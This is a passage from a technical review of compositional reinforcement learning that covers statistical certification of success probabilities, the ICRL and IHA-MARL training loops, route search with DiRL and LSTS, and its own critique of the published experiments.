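Extending a single test has the same effect. A tester may plan 59 runs of the whole task, see one failure, and continue to 93 runs because one failure in 93 also certifies 0.95. Each plan is valid alone, but a tester who combines them this way will accept a system with a true success probability of 0.95 about 7.5% of the time. If the tester keeps extending the test with no limit, a bound meant for a fixed number of runs will eventually give a wrong answer. *AnyRank* (2026), a method for ranking robot policies, links such adaptive stopping to many common forms of p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result.

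### Choosing the route by its test results

A planner that picks the route with the highest estimated success probability tends to pick one whose policies did better in testing than their true probabilities would predict. Suppose a labyrinth has ten separate routes of five rooms each, and every policy has a true success probability of 0.99. Each route then succeeds with probability 0.951. If the tester runs each policy 300 times, the highest of the ten route estimates will be about 0.97 on average.

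Choosing among agents adds the same bias. Klukas and Neary's planner favours the agent with the higher estimated success rate for each event. An agent with a true success probability of 0.97 has an estimated rate of at least 0.99 in 10% of tests with 128 runs. If three such agents are candidates, at least one reaches that rate 27% of the time.

### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the error probability by the number of tests that could take place, as in the chain of five. The labyrinth has twelve subtasks with up to ten tests each, or 120 in all. With the error probability divided by 120, a test without failures needs 759 runs to certify 0.9898, compared with 293 if there were only one test. All the bounds then hold at once with 95% confidence, so the planner can use any of them, whatever route it picks and whenever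 it stops. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (2025) uses the same principle to choose a policy from data, starting from error margins that hold for every candidate at once.

The correction can change whether a policy is accepted. GS and colleagues tested policies under nine combinations of sensor and actuator noise, with 10,000 runs for each. They accept a policy if, at 90% confidence, its failure probability is at most 5%. One policy for a simulated car failed in 4.60% of runs without noise, and the corrected upper bound was 5.10%, so they rejected the policy. Without the correction, the bound would have been about 4.9% and they would have accepted it.

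Dividing the error probability equally among the tests takes more runs than necessary when some tests finish early. *AnyRank* moves the error probability of settled comparisons to those still open. With this procedure, the first subtask to pass in the chain of five would need 449 runs, and the next four would need 428, 400, 360 and 293.

### Tests that may stop at any time

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each run, that all contain the true value at once with a stated probability. If $\mathrm{CI}_t$ is the interval after run $t$, the requirement is

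$$\mathbb{P}(p \in \mathrm{CI}_t \text{ for every } t \geq 1) \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

*AV-AIVAT* (2026), which evaluates agents in games with hidden information, uses confidence sequences so that a tester can stop or continue at any point. An interval for a fixed number of runs isn't valid if the tester keeps checking it and stops when it looks good.

For a single threshold, a simple version of this idea works like a bet. To test whether the whole task succeeds with probability above 0.95, the tester starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by $0.99/0.95 \approx 1.042$ after each success, and multiplies it by $0.01/0.05 = 0.2$ after each failure. If the true success probability is 0.95, the average multiplier is $0.95 \times 1.042 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 1$, and if it is lower, the average is below 1. So if the success probability doesn't exceed 0.95, the score does not grow on average, and the chance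 that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can accept the system as soon as the score reaches 20.

The score-based test takes 73 runs if none fails, compared with 59 for the fixed test, and 113 if one fails, but a failure doesn't end it. A system with a true success probability of 0.99 passes the fixed test only 55% of the time. It always passes the score-based test eventually, after about 120 runs on average.

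Researchers have recently adapted sequential tests to the comparison of robot policies, where every run takes time on real hardware. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced STEP, which compares the success rates of two policies after each run instead of after a fixed number of runs. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extended sequential testing to finer measures than success or failure, which can settle a comparison in fewer runs. Testing a contract is a simpler problem because it compares one policy's success rate with a fixed required probability.

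However, a confidence sequence accumulates evidence about one frozen policy, so it doesn't solve the problem of testing during training, where another 50,000 steps produce a different policy.

### A final test on fresh runs

The tester can also use the rough estimates during training, freeze the route and all its policies, and then run one new test whose results did not influence any earlier choice. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) does this for a learned controller, drawing the test states independently of both training and model selection. The paper also splits the error probability between the two quantities that the test measures.

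For the labyrinth, a final joint test of the five chosen subtasks would take 295 runs. If each run lasts at most 100 steps, the test would take at most 29,500 steps, about 2% of the 1.5 million steps in training.

The system would probably fail a test that requires 59 runs of each subtask without a failure, because training stops once the predicted success probability exceeds 0.95. A system whose true probability is 0.951 passes only 5% of the time. Certifying a margin that small would take an impractical number of runs. Even for a system at 0.97, a test that certifies 0.95 and passes the system 80% of the time needs about 630 runs of the whole task. To pass the 59-run test 80% of the time, a system needs a true success probability of 0.996. A designer who wants to certify 0.95 therefore has to set the training target well above it, and how far above depends on how many test runs are practical.

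## What happens when a policy cannot reach its required probability?

In the grid labyrinth, the policy for the upper lava room needed a success probability of 0.97 but stopped improving at 0.88. A designer can then train the policy for longer, require higher success probabilities in the other rooms, or send the agent along a different route. Neary and colleagues automate this choice with an algorithm called Iterative Compositional Reinforcement Learning (ICRL), which recalculates the required probabilities after every test.

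### The training loop

In ICRL, the designer sets $N_{train}$, the length of one batch of training, and $N_{max}$, the total training budget of each subtask. In the grid labyrinth they are 50,000 and 500,000 steps, so a subtask gets at most ten batches.

The algorithm builds the high-level model and sets every estimated success rate $\hat{\sigma}_c$ to 0. It then repeats these steps:

1. Check whether any required probabilities can still meet the task specification. If not, report that the problem is infeasible and stop.
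2. Solve for the required probabilities $p_c$.
3. Choose the subtask with the largest gap $p_c - \hat{\sigma}_c$.
4. Train that subtask's policy for one batch, starting each practice run from a random entry state.
5. Test the policy and replace its old estimate with the new one.
6. If the subtask has used up its budget, record the new estimate as a ceiling on $p_c$.
7. Find the route with the highest success probability under the current estimates. If that probability is above 0.95, return the route and the policies. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

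Step 7 uses the estimates rather than the required probabilities, so the returned route is the best one for the policies as they are. It may differ from the route the algorithm was training for.

From the second pass on, step 2 solves a modified version of the program for dividing the required probability. The flow constraints stay the same, and the rest becomes

$$\begin{aligned} \min_{x,\,p} \quad & \sum_c (p_c - \hat{\sigma}_c) \\ \text{subject to} \quad & p_c \geq \hat{\sigma}_c \quad \text{for every subtask,} \\ & p_c \leq \hat{\sigma}_c \quad \text{for every subtask whose budget has run out.} \end{aligned}$$

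The floor $p_c \geq \hat{\sigma}_c$ applies because requiring less than a policy already achieves has no benefit. Once a subtask has used up its budget, its estimate is both the floor and the ceiling, so its requirement stays equal to that estimate.

### Why a spent budget becomes a ceiling

Without the ceiling, the algorithm would never leave the lava route. Suppose the other three rooms on that route have met their requirements and the upper lava room is at 0.88. Finishing the route then requires that room's policy to rise by about 0.09. The alternative route needs five policies at 0.99, and four of them start from an estimate of 0, so the total rise is more than 4. Even if the lava room's policy never succeeded, the remaining rise on the lava route would be less than 1.

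The program would therefore keep requiring 0.97 in the lava room, and the algorithm would keep training the same policy. A low test result can't change the route, because the program treats any policy with budget left as able to reach any probability up to 1. The ceiling $p_4 \leq 0.88$ removes that assumption for one subtask. With it in place, no choice of requirements lets the lava route meet the specification, so the program has to select another route.

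The ceiling also guarantees that the loop ends. The solved requirements give the model a success probability of at least 0.95, and the loop continues only while the estimates give 0.95 or less. So, barring an exact tie, at least one subtask's requirement exceeds its estimate. That subtask must have budget left, because the ceiling keeps the requirement of any subtask without budget from exceeding its estimate. Each pass therefore uses one of the 120 batches (ten for each of twelve subtasks), and the loop stops after at most 6 million steps, either with a working route or with the answer "infeasible".

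### Tightening the other requirements by hand

Take a chain of four subtasks that must succeed with probability 0.95 overall. Before training, each subtask needs $0.95^{1/4} \approx 0.9873$. If one of them uses up its budget at a success rate of $\hat{\sigma}$, the other three must make up the difference, and each needs

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{\hat{\sigma}}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The last column of the table shows how many failure-free test runs are needed to certify that requirement for one subtask at 95% confidence.

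| Estimate of the stuck subtask | Requirement for each of the others | Test runs for each |
|---|---|---|
| none stuck | 0.9873 | 234 |
| 0.97 | 0.9931 | 432 |
| 0.96 | 0.9965 | 859 |
| 0.955 | 0.9983 | 1,713 |
| 0.94 | impossible | – |

If one subtask is stuck at a success probability of 0.97, each of the other three may fail only 0.69% of the time, down from 1.27%. This allowance falls to zero as the stuck subtask's probability approaches 0.95. At 0.94, each of the other three would need a probability above 1, so the route is ruled out however good their policies become.

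Limits on the success probabilities of several subtasks can also combine to rule out a route. If two subtasks can each reach at most 0.97, the route can reach at most $0.97^2 \approx 0.941$, although either limit alone would leave it usable.

### What happened in the lava room

During the first 800,000 steps of the run that Neary and colleagues describe in detail, ICRL trained only the four subtasks on the lava route. The upper lava room took ten of the sixteen training batches because the gap between its required and estimated success probabilities was repeatedly the largest. When that room's training budget ran out, its estimate of 0.88 became an upper bound, and the program switched to a plan through five rooms without lava.

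| Subtasks | Required probability at 600,000 steps | At 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (upper lava room) | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0 (lava route) | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 5 and 9 (lava route) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1, 3, 8 and 10 (route without lava) | 0 | 0.99 |
| 11 (route without lava) | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| 2, 6 and 7 (on neither route) | 0 | 0 |

The values for the lava route at 1 million steps are lower bounds left over from earlier tests, since the plan no longer uses those rooms. The route's four estimates multiply to about 0.84, which shows how far it was from the target. ICRL had not yet trained the policy for subtask 11, so the 0.57 listed for it is probably the success rate of the untrained network, whose nearly random moves get through an easy room more than half the time.

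The three subtasks that were on neither route received no training. In the remaining steps, ICRL trained in the five new rooms until the predicted success probability rose above 0.95.

In the version where the agent sees only an image of its surroundings, the policy for the upper lava room reached a success probability of 0.94, and the model predicted 0.91 for the whole route, four percentage points below the required 0.95. The 0.94 alone was enough to exclude the route. ICRL again switched to the five rooms without lava. A designer willing to accept 0.90 could have stopped there and avoided training five policies.

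The ball version had a smaller budget of 250,000 steps per subtask and followed the same pattern. The ceiling works the same way when the environment changes after training. In *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Neary, Ellis and colleagues (2023) put a barricade in a ground robot's path. The blocked subtask's success rate stayed at 0, and the program sent the robot round the other side of a building.

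### How much training the decomposition saves

Neary and colleagues also trained a single policy for the whole grid labyrinth, with the same learning algorithm, settings and network size. It took roughly 30 million steps to meet the specification, while ICRL took fewer than 2 million. In the ball version, the single policy still hadn't met the specification after more than 13 million steps. They compare this with 450,000 steps for ICRL, but elsewhere in the paper they put a complete run at roughly 800,000. Even by that larger figure, the single policy had used about sixteen times as many steps as ICRL.

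The grid comparison has been called unfair because ICRL receives the entry and exit conditions and the single policy doesn't. Someone had to work out where the doorways are, and that knowledge turns one distant reward into several nearby ones.

The step counts also exclude ICRL's test runs. With about thirty passes and 300 tests per pass, ICRL makes about 9,000 test runs. If each lasts at most 100 steps (the illustrative time limit from the lava room's contract), testing adds at most 900,000 steps to the 1.5 million for training. The advantage over 30 million steps could then fall from about twentyfold to about twelvefold, which is still large.

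### Carrying floors and ceilings into a new labyrinth

In the experiment with four labyrinths built from the same six rooms, ICRL copied the lower and upper bounds on subtask success probabilities from each labyrinth into the high-level model of the next. The program then picks the route that needs the smallest total improvement, which isn't always the one with the fewest subtasks.

Suppose a new labyrinth has two routes, a short one through three rooms that no policy has learned yet and a long one through five rooms, four of which have policies tested at 0.995. The short route needs a total rise of $3 \times 0.983 \approx 2.95$. On the long route, the success probabilities of the four old policies multiply to 0.980, so the fifth policy needs only 0.969. The program chooses the long route because it needs a smaller total rise. In the fourth labyrinth, the copied floors alone put the predicted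 success probability above 0.95, so ICRL trained nothing.

If a room's policy used up its training budget in the first labyrinth, the ceiling copied from there also excludes that policy from every later route that requires a higher success probability, unless the designer allows more training.

### Letting another agent take over

When a single agent cannot reach the required probability on a subtask, ICRL can only set stricter requirements for other subtasks or choose a different route. In a team, another agent may be able to complete the subtask. Klukas and Neary extend ICRL's loop to cover this case in an algorithm called Iterative Heterogeneous Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (IHA-MARL).

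IHA-MARL keeps a separate policy and a separate estimate $\sigma_{i,x}$ for each pair of an agent $i$ and an event $x$, such as the rook pressing the yellow plate. The variable $z_{i,x}$ is 1 if the plan assigns event $x$ to agent $i$ and 0 otherwise. The requirement for the event is $p_x$, and $d_x$ is the discounted number of times that the team attempts it. The program is

$$\begin{aligned} \min_{z,\,p,\,d} \quad & \sum_x \Big( p_x - \sum_i \sigma_{i,x}\, z_{i,x} \Big) && (1) \\ \text{subject to} \quad & \sum_i z_{i,x} \leq 1 && (2) \\ & \sum_i \sigma_{i,x}\, z_{i,x} \leq p_x \leq \sum_i z_{i,x} && (3) \\ & d_x = 0 \ \text{ if no agent has event } x && (4) \\ & p_x \leq \sigma_{i,x} + (1 - \sigma_{i,x})(1 - z_{i,x}) \ \text{ if pair } (i,x) \text{ has no budget left} && (5) \\ & A z \leq b && (6) \\ & \sum_x r_x\, d_x\, p_x \geq p_{team} R^* && (7) \end{aligned}$$

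together with a balance of attempts at each stage $u$ before the end:

$$\sum_{x \in \mathrm{out}(u)} d_x = \mathbb{1}\{u = u_I\} + \gamma \sum_{x \in \mathrm{in}(u)} d_x\, p_x.$$

Line 2 assigns each event to at most one agent. Line 3 sets the floor at the chosen agent's estimate and forces the requirement to 0 when no agent is assigned the event, and line 4 keeps the team from attempting an unassigned event. Line 6 restricts which agents may do which events. For example, the knight can't press the yellow and blue plates by itself when both must be down at the same time. In line 7, $r_x$ is 1 for events that complete the task and 0 for all others, so the left side is the discounted probability of completion. The balance equation is the same as in the labyrinth, with the discount factor $\gamma$ added. The solver is again Gurobi.

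Line 5 sets a ceiling on $p_x$ for each pair of agent and event. If the plan assigns the event to that agent, $z_{i,x} = 1$ and the line becomes $p_x \leq \sigma_{i,x}$. If it doesn't, the line becomes $p_x \leq 1$, which has no effect. So if the first agent assigned to an event is stuck at 0.60, that ceiling no longer applies once the plan assigns the event to another agent.

The estimates in ICRL's objective are constants, but here the program selects which agent's estimate to subtract. If an event requires a probability of 0.98, the gap is 0.08 for an agent already at 0.90 and 0.98 for an untrained agent. The objective therefore favors the experienced agent until its maximum achievable probability is found to be below 0.98.

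At the start, however, all estimates are 0, so nothing in the program favors one permitted agent over another. IHA-MARL identifies an unsuitable agent by training it and observing that it fails. Each time the program is solved, IHA-MARL trains up to ten pairs with the largest gaps, whereas ICRL trains one subtask. IHA-MARL stops when no chosen pair has a gap, the program becomes infeasible, or an overall training budget runs out.

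### Reassignments in Chess-Maze

Chess-Maze has two paths to the throne. The upper path in the team's first plan had five events, and the lower path in its last plan had six. Each pair could train for at most 5,000 practice runs, in batches of 1,250. Every move had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random neighbouring move.

IHA-MARL began with the upper path and assigned the king to the yellow plate. Only the knight can reach that plate early on, by jumping over walls, and the king's success rate was 0.01. The king's success rate for reaching the throne was also only 0.55, possibly because random moves sent it into lava. The knight could have taken over the plate, but the rules allow only the king to go to the throne. If the budget runs out with the king still at 0.55, the upper path is therefore ruled out, whatever the other assignments are.

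After about 0.94 million steps, the plan moved to the lower path. Klukas and Neary count every practice run as 50 steps, even if it ended sooner. The table shows how the estimated success rate of the agent assigned to each event changed during training. Numbers in the event names distinguish occurrences of the same event, and a dash means the plan didn't use that event.

| Event on the lower path | 1.31 million steps | 1.88 million | 2.50 million | 2.75 million |
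|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue plate, $B_3$ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Red plate, $R_2$ | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blue plate, $B_5$ | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | 0.98 |
| Yellow plate, $Y_5$ | 0.98 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| Yellow plate, $Y_4$ | – | – | 1.00 | – |
| Blue plate, $B_4$ | – | – | 0.02 | – |
| Purple plate, $P_1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Throne, $T_2$ | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

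The first agents assigned to $B_3$ and $R_2$ never succeeded, and both events were reassigned to the knight. For the gate that needs two plates held down together, the plan briefly put the yellow plate before the blue one ($Y_4$, then $B_4$), but the agent on the blue plate succeeded in only 2% of its tests, and the plan went back to blue first. Giving the purple plate to the rook left the knight free to press the blue one.

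The longer path also raised the required success probability. If the five-event path sets $R^*$, the extra event's discount of 0.99 means that the success probabilities on a six-event path must multiply to at least $0.95 / 0.99 \approx 0.960$. Klukas and Neary measured each final rate over 128 tests and rounded it to two decimals. These rates multiply to between 0.961 and 0.969, only slightly above the requirement.

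Klukas and Neary report this table for a single random seed. It illustrates the mechanism well but gives little evidence of how often reassignment rescues a team.

### Three benchmarks and a timing comparison

Klukas and Neary also tested IHA-MARL on three cooperative games with five seeds each. In Cooperative Buttons, three agents press buttons to open the way for one another, and two of them must hold a red button together. In Four Buttons, two agents press four buttons, and pressing red before yellow makes the attempt fail. In Asymmetric Advantages, two cooks on separate sides of a kitchen make and deliver soup from a shared pot.

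IHA-MARL reached an observed success rate of 100% in all three games by the end of the plotted budgets of 2.5 million, 3 million and 1 million steps. The three baselines were less consistent across the games. One trains every agent on the whole team task, ATAD uses one fixed division of the task, and LOTaD chooses among ten candidate divisions while it learns. IHA-MARL's teams took somewhat longer to finish in some games, as expected when only one subtask runs at a time.

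The comparison mixes several differences:

- IHA-MARL learned with tables of values, one for each state and action, and the baselines trained neural networks.
- The baselines' step counters add up the steps of all agents, so one moment in a three-agent game counts as three steps.
- At each checkpoint, IHA-MARL played 20 games without random exploration. The baselines played one, with a policy that still chose its actions at random.
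- In the kitchen game, IHA-MARL treated the cooking time as a component with a calculated success probability, so it had nothing to learn there.

The experiments on the three games don't compare IHA-MARL with a version that keeps assignments fixed. The 100% results therefore support the combination of decomposition, simple learners and reassignment, and the only direct evidence for reassignment itself is the Chess-Maze run.

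The timing comparison is weaker still. In pilot runs on one processor thread, the baselines' training loops took about 7 to 11 times as long as IHA-MARL's. In Cooperative Buttons, the medians were 1.1 seconds for IHA-MARL and 10.2 to 10.8 seconds for the baselines. The pilots used three seeds and stopped at a nominal 100,000 steps, between a tenth and a thirtieth of the plotted budgets. They measured the time to process those steps, not the time to reach a given success rate. Updating a table also takes much less computation than updating a network, so much of the gap may have nothing to do with contracts. IHA-MARL's timer also covers solving the program and validating the policies, which counts against it in the comparison. Klukas and Neary say that the pilots don't establish a speed-up over full training budgets.

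### A spent budget is a poor sign of the limit

Both algorithms treat a policy as finished when its budget runs out. The ceiling should be the best success probability that further training could reach, and Neary and colleagues describe the budget as a stand-in for that.

When Neary and colleagues repeated the grid experiment with ten random seeds, the lava room's policy reached a success rate of roughly 0.8 in some runs. In others it used the whole training budget without learning to cross the room. The room was the same in every run, so a ceiling of 0 must reflect the learner's limits, not the room's. The grid version gives a reward only at the exit, so a policy that never reaches the exit gets no reward to learn from.

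Neary and colleagues attribute the 0.88 to the 10% chance that an action fails, and write that the policy can't reach 0.97 however long it trains. Their image-based experiment makes me doubt this explanation, because the agent there reached 0.94 in the same room with less information. Its image depends only on its position and direction, so a policy that observes these directly could copy every one of its choices. The policy that stopped at 0.88 could therefore have reached about 0.94, and chance doesn't usually produce a six-point difference over 300 test runs. This doesn't show whether the policy could also reach 0.97. In a grid with 1,600 states and known failure chances, standard planning algorithms could calculate the highest possible success probability exactly, but nobody can do this when the environment is unknown.

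A ceiling that is too low doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but it may lead the algorithm to abandon a good route. ICRL never raises a ceiling once set, so it may also declare infeasible a task that a second attempt with a new seed would solve. A budget that is too large wastes training steps. Doubling it in the labyrinth would have added up to 500,000 steps in the lava room before the switch.

ICRL also records the most recent estimate, rather than the best one, as the ceiling. If the last batch of training makes a policy worse, which happens in reinforcement learning, the ceiling describes the worse policy. Saving a copy of the policy after every batch and keeping the one with the best results would avoid this, provided the tester evaluates the chosen copy again on fresh runs.

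### When the answer is "infeasible"

If every route is blocked, ICRL reports that the problem is infeasible. It doesn't name the subtask that blocked it, and the remedies that Neary and colleagues suggest (a looser specification, more training or additional subtasks) leave the designer to work out where to start. (Both papers word the first remedy as "lower $\delta$", but that would make the task harder, so they must mean raising it.)

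The high-level model contains enough information for more specific advice. Suppose the only route has four subtasks, all out of budget, with estimates of 0.97, 0.97, 0.995 and 1.00. They multiply to 0.936. The designer can raise one estimate at a time to 1 and recalculate:

- Raising either 0.97 to 1 gives 0.965, so fixing one of these two subtasks would be enough. It would need a success probability of at least 0.984.
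- Raising the 0.995 to 1 gives only 0.941, so work on that subtask alone can't rescue the route.

With several routes, the designer solves the high-level model once for each subtask that is out of budget, which takes at most twelve quick calculations in the labyrinth. The designer can also use the unmodified model to find how far the specification would have to be relaxed. In this example, the designer would have to accept a failure probability of about 6.4%.

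For a team, the designer would repeat the calculation for each agent-event pair. Even when every event has a capable agent, the assignment rules in line 6 may be the obstacle. For example, the only two agents that can hold two plates together may also be the only ones that can do something else needed at the same time.

These calculations show where a better policy would help, but not how to get one. The subtask may need a new seed, a denser reward, a longer time limit or, as in AutoSpec, different entry and exit conditions. The records of the failed test runs can narrow down the options. If most failures are timeouts, a longer limit may be enough. If the agent fails mainly when it starts from one corner of the entry set, changing the set's boundary is more likely to help than more training.

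## Can a planner choose the route while the policies are still being learned?

ICRL, the training loop of Neary and colleagues, computes a required success probability for every room before training any policy. In the labyrinth, this led it to spend its first 800,000 training steps on the lava route. A planner can instead set no requirements, measure how often each policy succeeds, and pick the route whose success rates have the highest product. DiRL, the 2021 algorithm of Jothimurugan and colleagues, does this by training policies while it searches an abstract graph whose vertices are regions of states and whose edges are subtasks.

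### Success rates as distances

The planner in DiRL is Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route on a map. It repeatedly visits the nearest vertex that it hasn't visited yet and updates the distances to that vertex's neighbours. The lengths of the edges must add up along a route and can't be negative. Success probabilities multiply instead, so Jothimurugan and colleagues take logarithms. If the policy for edge $e$ succeeds with probability $P(e)$, the length of the edge is

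$$c(e) = -\log P(e), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_j c(e_j) = -\log \prod_j P(e_j).$$

The shortest route is therefore the most reliable one. An edge with a success rate of 0.99 has length 0.010, one with 0.50 has length 0.693, and one whose policy never succeeds has infinite length. If a task requires a success probability of 0.95, its route can have a length of at most 0.051.

A designer could train a policy for every edge and then run the search once. This would waste training on edges that no good route uses. It would also leave open where each policy should start practising, since that depends on how the agent gets there. DiRL avoids both problems by training an edge's policy only when the search needs the edge's length. It repeats these steps:

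1. Pick the unvisited vertex $u$ with the shortest known distance from the start.
2. Run the policies along the shortest known path to $u$ and collect the states in which successful runs enter its region.
3. If $u$ is a final vertex, return the path and stop.
4. Otherwise, train one policy for each edge out of $u$, with practice runs that start from the collected states. Estimate each success rate and record the new paths.

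Step 2 trains each policy from the states in which the previous policy finishes. Every policy on the returned route has therefore been trained on the same mix of starting states that it will start from in operation.

Restarting practice runs from collected states requires a simulator that can return to any state it has reached before. Without such a simulator, Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest running the earlier policies from the beginning each time and restarting the run when they fail. If those policies succeed together 75% of the time, a quarter of the attempts end before the new policy gets to practice.

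### A graph worked by hand

Suppose an agent starts in $S$ and has to reach $G$. It can go through room $A$ or room $B$, and both lead to room $C$, which has the only door to $G$. The success rates below are invented, and the table lists the search steps in order.

| Vertex visited | Success rate to here | Distance | Policies trained next | New distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ | 1 | 0 | $S \to A$: 0.98; $S \to B$: 0.90 | $A$: 0.020; $B$: 0.105 |
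| $A$ | 0.98 | 0.020 | $A \to C$: 0.95 | $C$: 0.071 |
| $C$ | 0.931 | 0.071 | $C \to G$: 0.80 | $G$: 0.295 |
| $B$ | 0.90 | 0.105 | $B \to C$: 0.99 | $C$ through $B$: 0.115 |
| $G$ | 0.745 | 0.295 | none | – |

DiRL returns the route through $A$, with a success rate of 0.745, after training all five policies. If the policy for $C \to G$ had reached 0.98, the distance to $G$ would have been 0.092, less than the distance to $B$, and the search would have ended without training $B \to C$.

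### When the best way in is a bad place to start

Suppose that a strip of lava crosses room $C$. The door from $A$ is on the far side of the strip from the exit, and the door from $B$ is next to the exit. DiRL trained the policy for $C \to G$ from the states in which the agent arrives from $A$, so the policy had to get past the lava and reached only 0.80. A policy trained from $B$'s door could have reached 0.99, and the whole route through $B$ would then have succeeded with probability $0.90 \times 0.99 \times 0.99 \approx 0.88$.

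DiRL never detects this, because it visits each vertex only once and has already visited $C$ by the time it trains $B \to C$.

Dijkstra's algorithm can't make this mistake when edge lengths are fixed, because the shortest path to $C$ is then also the best start to any route through $C$. Here the length of $C \to G$ depends on how the agent reached $C$. Jothimurugan and colleagues acknowledge that their costs aren't fixed and call the visiting order "an effective heuristic".

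Their guarantee is about the returned route. If $\rho$ is the route and $c(\rho)$ is its total length, then

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{the run satisfies the specification}) \geq e^{-c(\rho)}.$$

In the example, the bound of 0.745 is correct, but it doesn't imply that 0.745 is the best available. The theorem doesn't concern the route through $B$.

As with Theorem 1, the proof multiplies success probabilities along the route. Here each probability is for an agent starting from the states in which the earlier policies leave it, so the product is exactly the chance of completing all the edges in order. The theorem states an inequality because a run can also satisfy the specification without completing those edges. For example, an agent that misses $A$ may still reach $G$ through $B$ and $C$. The lengths in the theorem use true success probabilities, while the algorithm has only estimates from sample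 runs.

A designer could fix the example by treating "$C$ through $A$" and "$C$ through $B$" as two vertices, each with its own policy for the last edge. However, the number of policies grows quickly. A chain of four such diamonds has 16 edges, but keeping every history separate would take 60 policies.

AutoSpec, Ambadkar and colleagues' program for redrawing regions after a failure, might repair this one with less computation. Suppose it cut $C$ down to the part near the exit, and the retrained policy for $A \to C$ reached this smaller region only 80% of the time. The route through $A$ would then have a success rate of 0.784, compared with 0.891 through $B$, so a new search would choose the route through $B$.

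Another limit, Jothimurugan and colleagues point out, is that DiRL commits to one route for all runs. If half of the runs end a subtask on the left of a room and half on the right, the best plan may be to continue through a different door from each side, but DiRL has to send them all through the same one.

### Experiments in rooms and with a robot arm

Jothimurugan and colleagues compared DiRL with five other learners in buildings where the agent's state is a point $(x, y)$ and its action is a speed and a direction. SPECTRL and a method based on the logic TLTL turn the formula into a reward for the whole task. QRM and HRM use reward machines, which are automata with rewards on their transitions. R-AVI, a hierarchical method, also plans over regions, but it trains every edge policy several times as its starting states change.

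One formula sends the agent to the top-right corner of the nine-room building by way of another corner. This is a good test of planning because the obstacle makes the top-left corner harder to reach, but an agent that takes the easier first leg, to the bottom-right corner, then runs into the walls. Only DiRL learned the task. When the formula left out the obstacle, R-AVI was the only baseline that succeeded.

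The sixteen-room building tests longer tasks. Each segment of a task takes the agent to the diagonally opposite corner of a rectangle of rooms through either of the other two corners. None of the baselines handled more than one segment. DiRL learned tasks of up to four segments, or eight subtasks in a row, including in a version with many blocked doors. With the simulated robot arm, it learned three block pick-and-place tasks, while the baselines were ineffective.

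Jothimurugan and colleagues plot these success rates as curves, averaged over ten runs in the buildings and five with the arm. DiRL returns nothing until its search ends, so they drew each curve by rerunning the whole algorithm with increasing training budgets per edge. In the nine rooms, the largest budget was 30,000 episodes of 20 steps, or 600,000 steps per edge.

The number of training steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges in the graph, which was much better than the baselines. But a graph can have far more edges than a route. In a 10-by-10 grid of rooms where the agent can only go right or down and every policy is equally reliable, the goal is the farthest vertex, so DiRL visits all the others first and trains 180 policies for a route that uses 18. Lazy training saves a lot only when some rooms are so unreliable that everything behind them is farther away than the goal.

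### Deciding during training which edge gets more practice

DiRL trains every edge for the same preset number of steps, which may be too many for an empty room and too few for one with lava. *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shukla, Wright and colleagues, 2024) introduces LSTS, a method that instead uses a rule to divide training among the edges in short bursts.

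A component called the teacher keeps a score $Q(e)$ for each edge that the agent can currently practise. It usually picks the edge with the highest score and sometimes picks one at random. The learner, called the student, trains on that edge for a short burst and gets an average return $g$, and the score becomes

$$Q(e) \leftarrow \alpha g + (1 - \alpha)\, Q(e).$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how quickly old results lose influence. An edge counts as learned when its success rate is at least a threshold $\eta$ and its return has stopped changing. LSTS then discards every edge that was useful only for reaching the region the agent can now reach, and adds the edges that lead out of that region. It never needs to restart the simulator mid-task, because the agent reaches each new starting region by following the policies it has already learned.

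Shukla and colleagues compared the methods on a grid task in which the agent picks up either of two keys, opens a door and reaches a goal without touching lava. They averaged the results over ten trials.

| Method | Training steps (millions) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| LSTS | 2.72 | 0.96 |
| LSTS, continuing to the next subtask without a reset | 2.45 | 0.95 |
| DiRL with the stopping rule from LSTS | 4.06 | 0.95 |
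| DiRL | 5.47 | 0.94 |
| Best of four other methods | 50 | 0.05 |

The third row separates two sources of the saving. Ending each edge's training once its policy has converged cuts about 1.4 million steps from DiRL's total, and choosing which edges to train cuts another 1.3 million. Together they reduce the number of steps by a factor of two compared with DiRL, although Shukla and colleagues write of savings by orders of magnitude.

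LSTS reached the target success rate 2 million steps sooner than the version of DiRL with the stopping rule on a simulated wheeled robot, and half a million steps sooner on a simulated arm. In a search-and-rescue task with 24 possible routes, LSTS reached a success rate of 0.87 after 8.61 million steps. The table for that task has no result for DiRL.

LSTS tries to find a good enough route with little training, not the best one. In the example with rooms $A$ and $B$, suppose $\eta$ is 0.9 and the way through $A$ converges first. LSTS then discards the edges through $B$ and practises only $C \to G$, which can't exceed 0.80 from $A$'s side of the lava. The published loop ends only when an edge converges and no new edges follow, so here it would run forever. Shukla and colleagues suggest still practising discarded edges occasionally, which would eventually find the better route.

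They also claim that the assembled policies satisfy the whole task with probability at least $\eta$. This doesn't follow from the convergence test alone, because failures compound along the route. A designer who wants a 0.95 probability of completing all three subtasks on a route has to set $\eta$ to about 0.983.

Spreading training over many edges can also leave each edge with too little practice, which is why AutoSpec had too few successful runs to improve on LSTS in the 100-room task.

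### Choosing among policies that already exist

*Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) passes states from one policy to the next as DiRL does, but starts with a graph of policies that are already trained. Each run of a policy has a loss, such as how close a drone came to an obstacle, and the loss of a route is the largest loss among its policies. The algorithm looks for the route with the lowest *value-at-risk*, which is the smallest level that the route's loss stays within with probability at least $1 - \alpha$.

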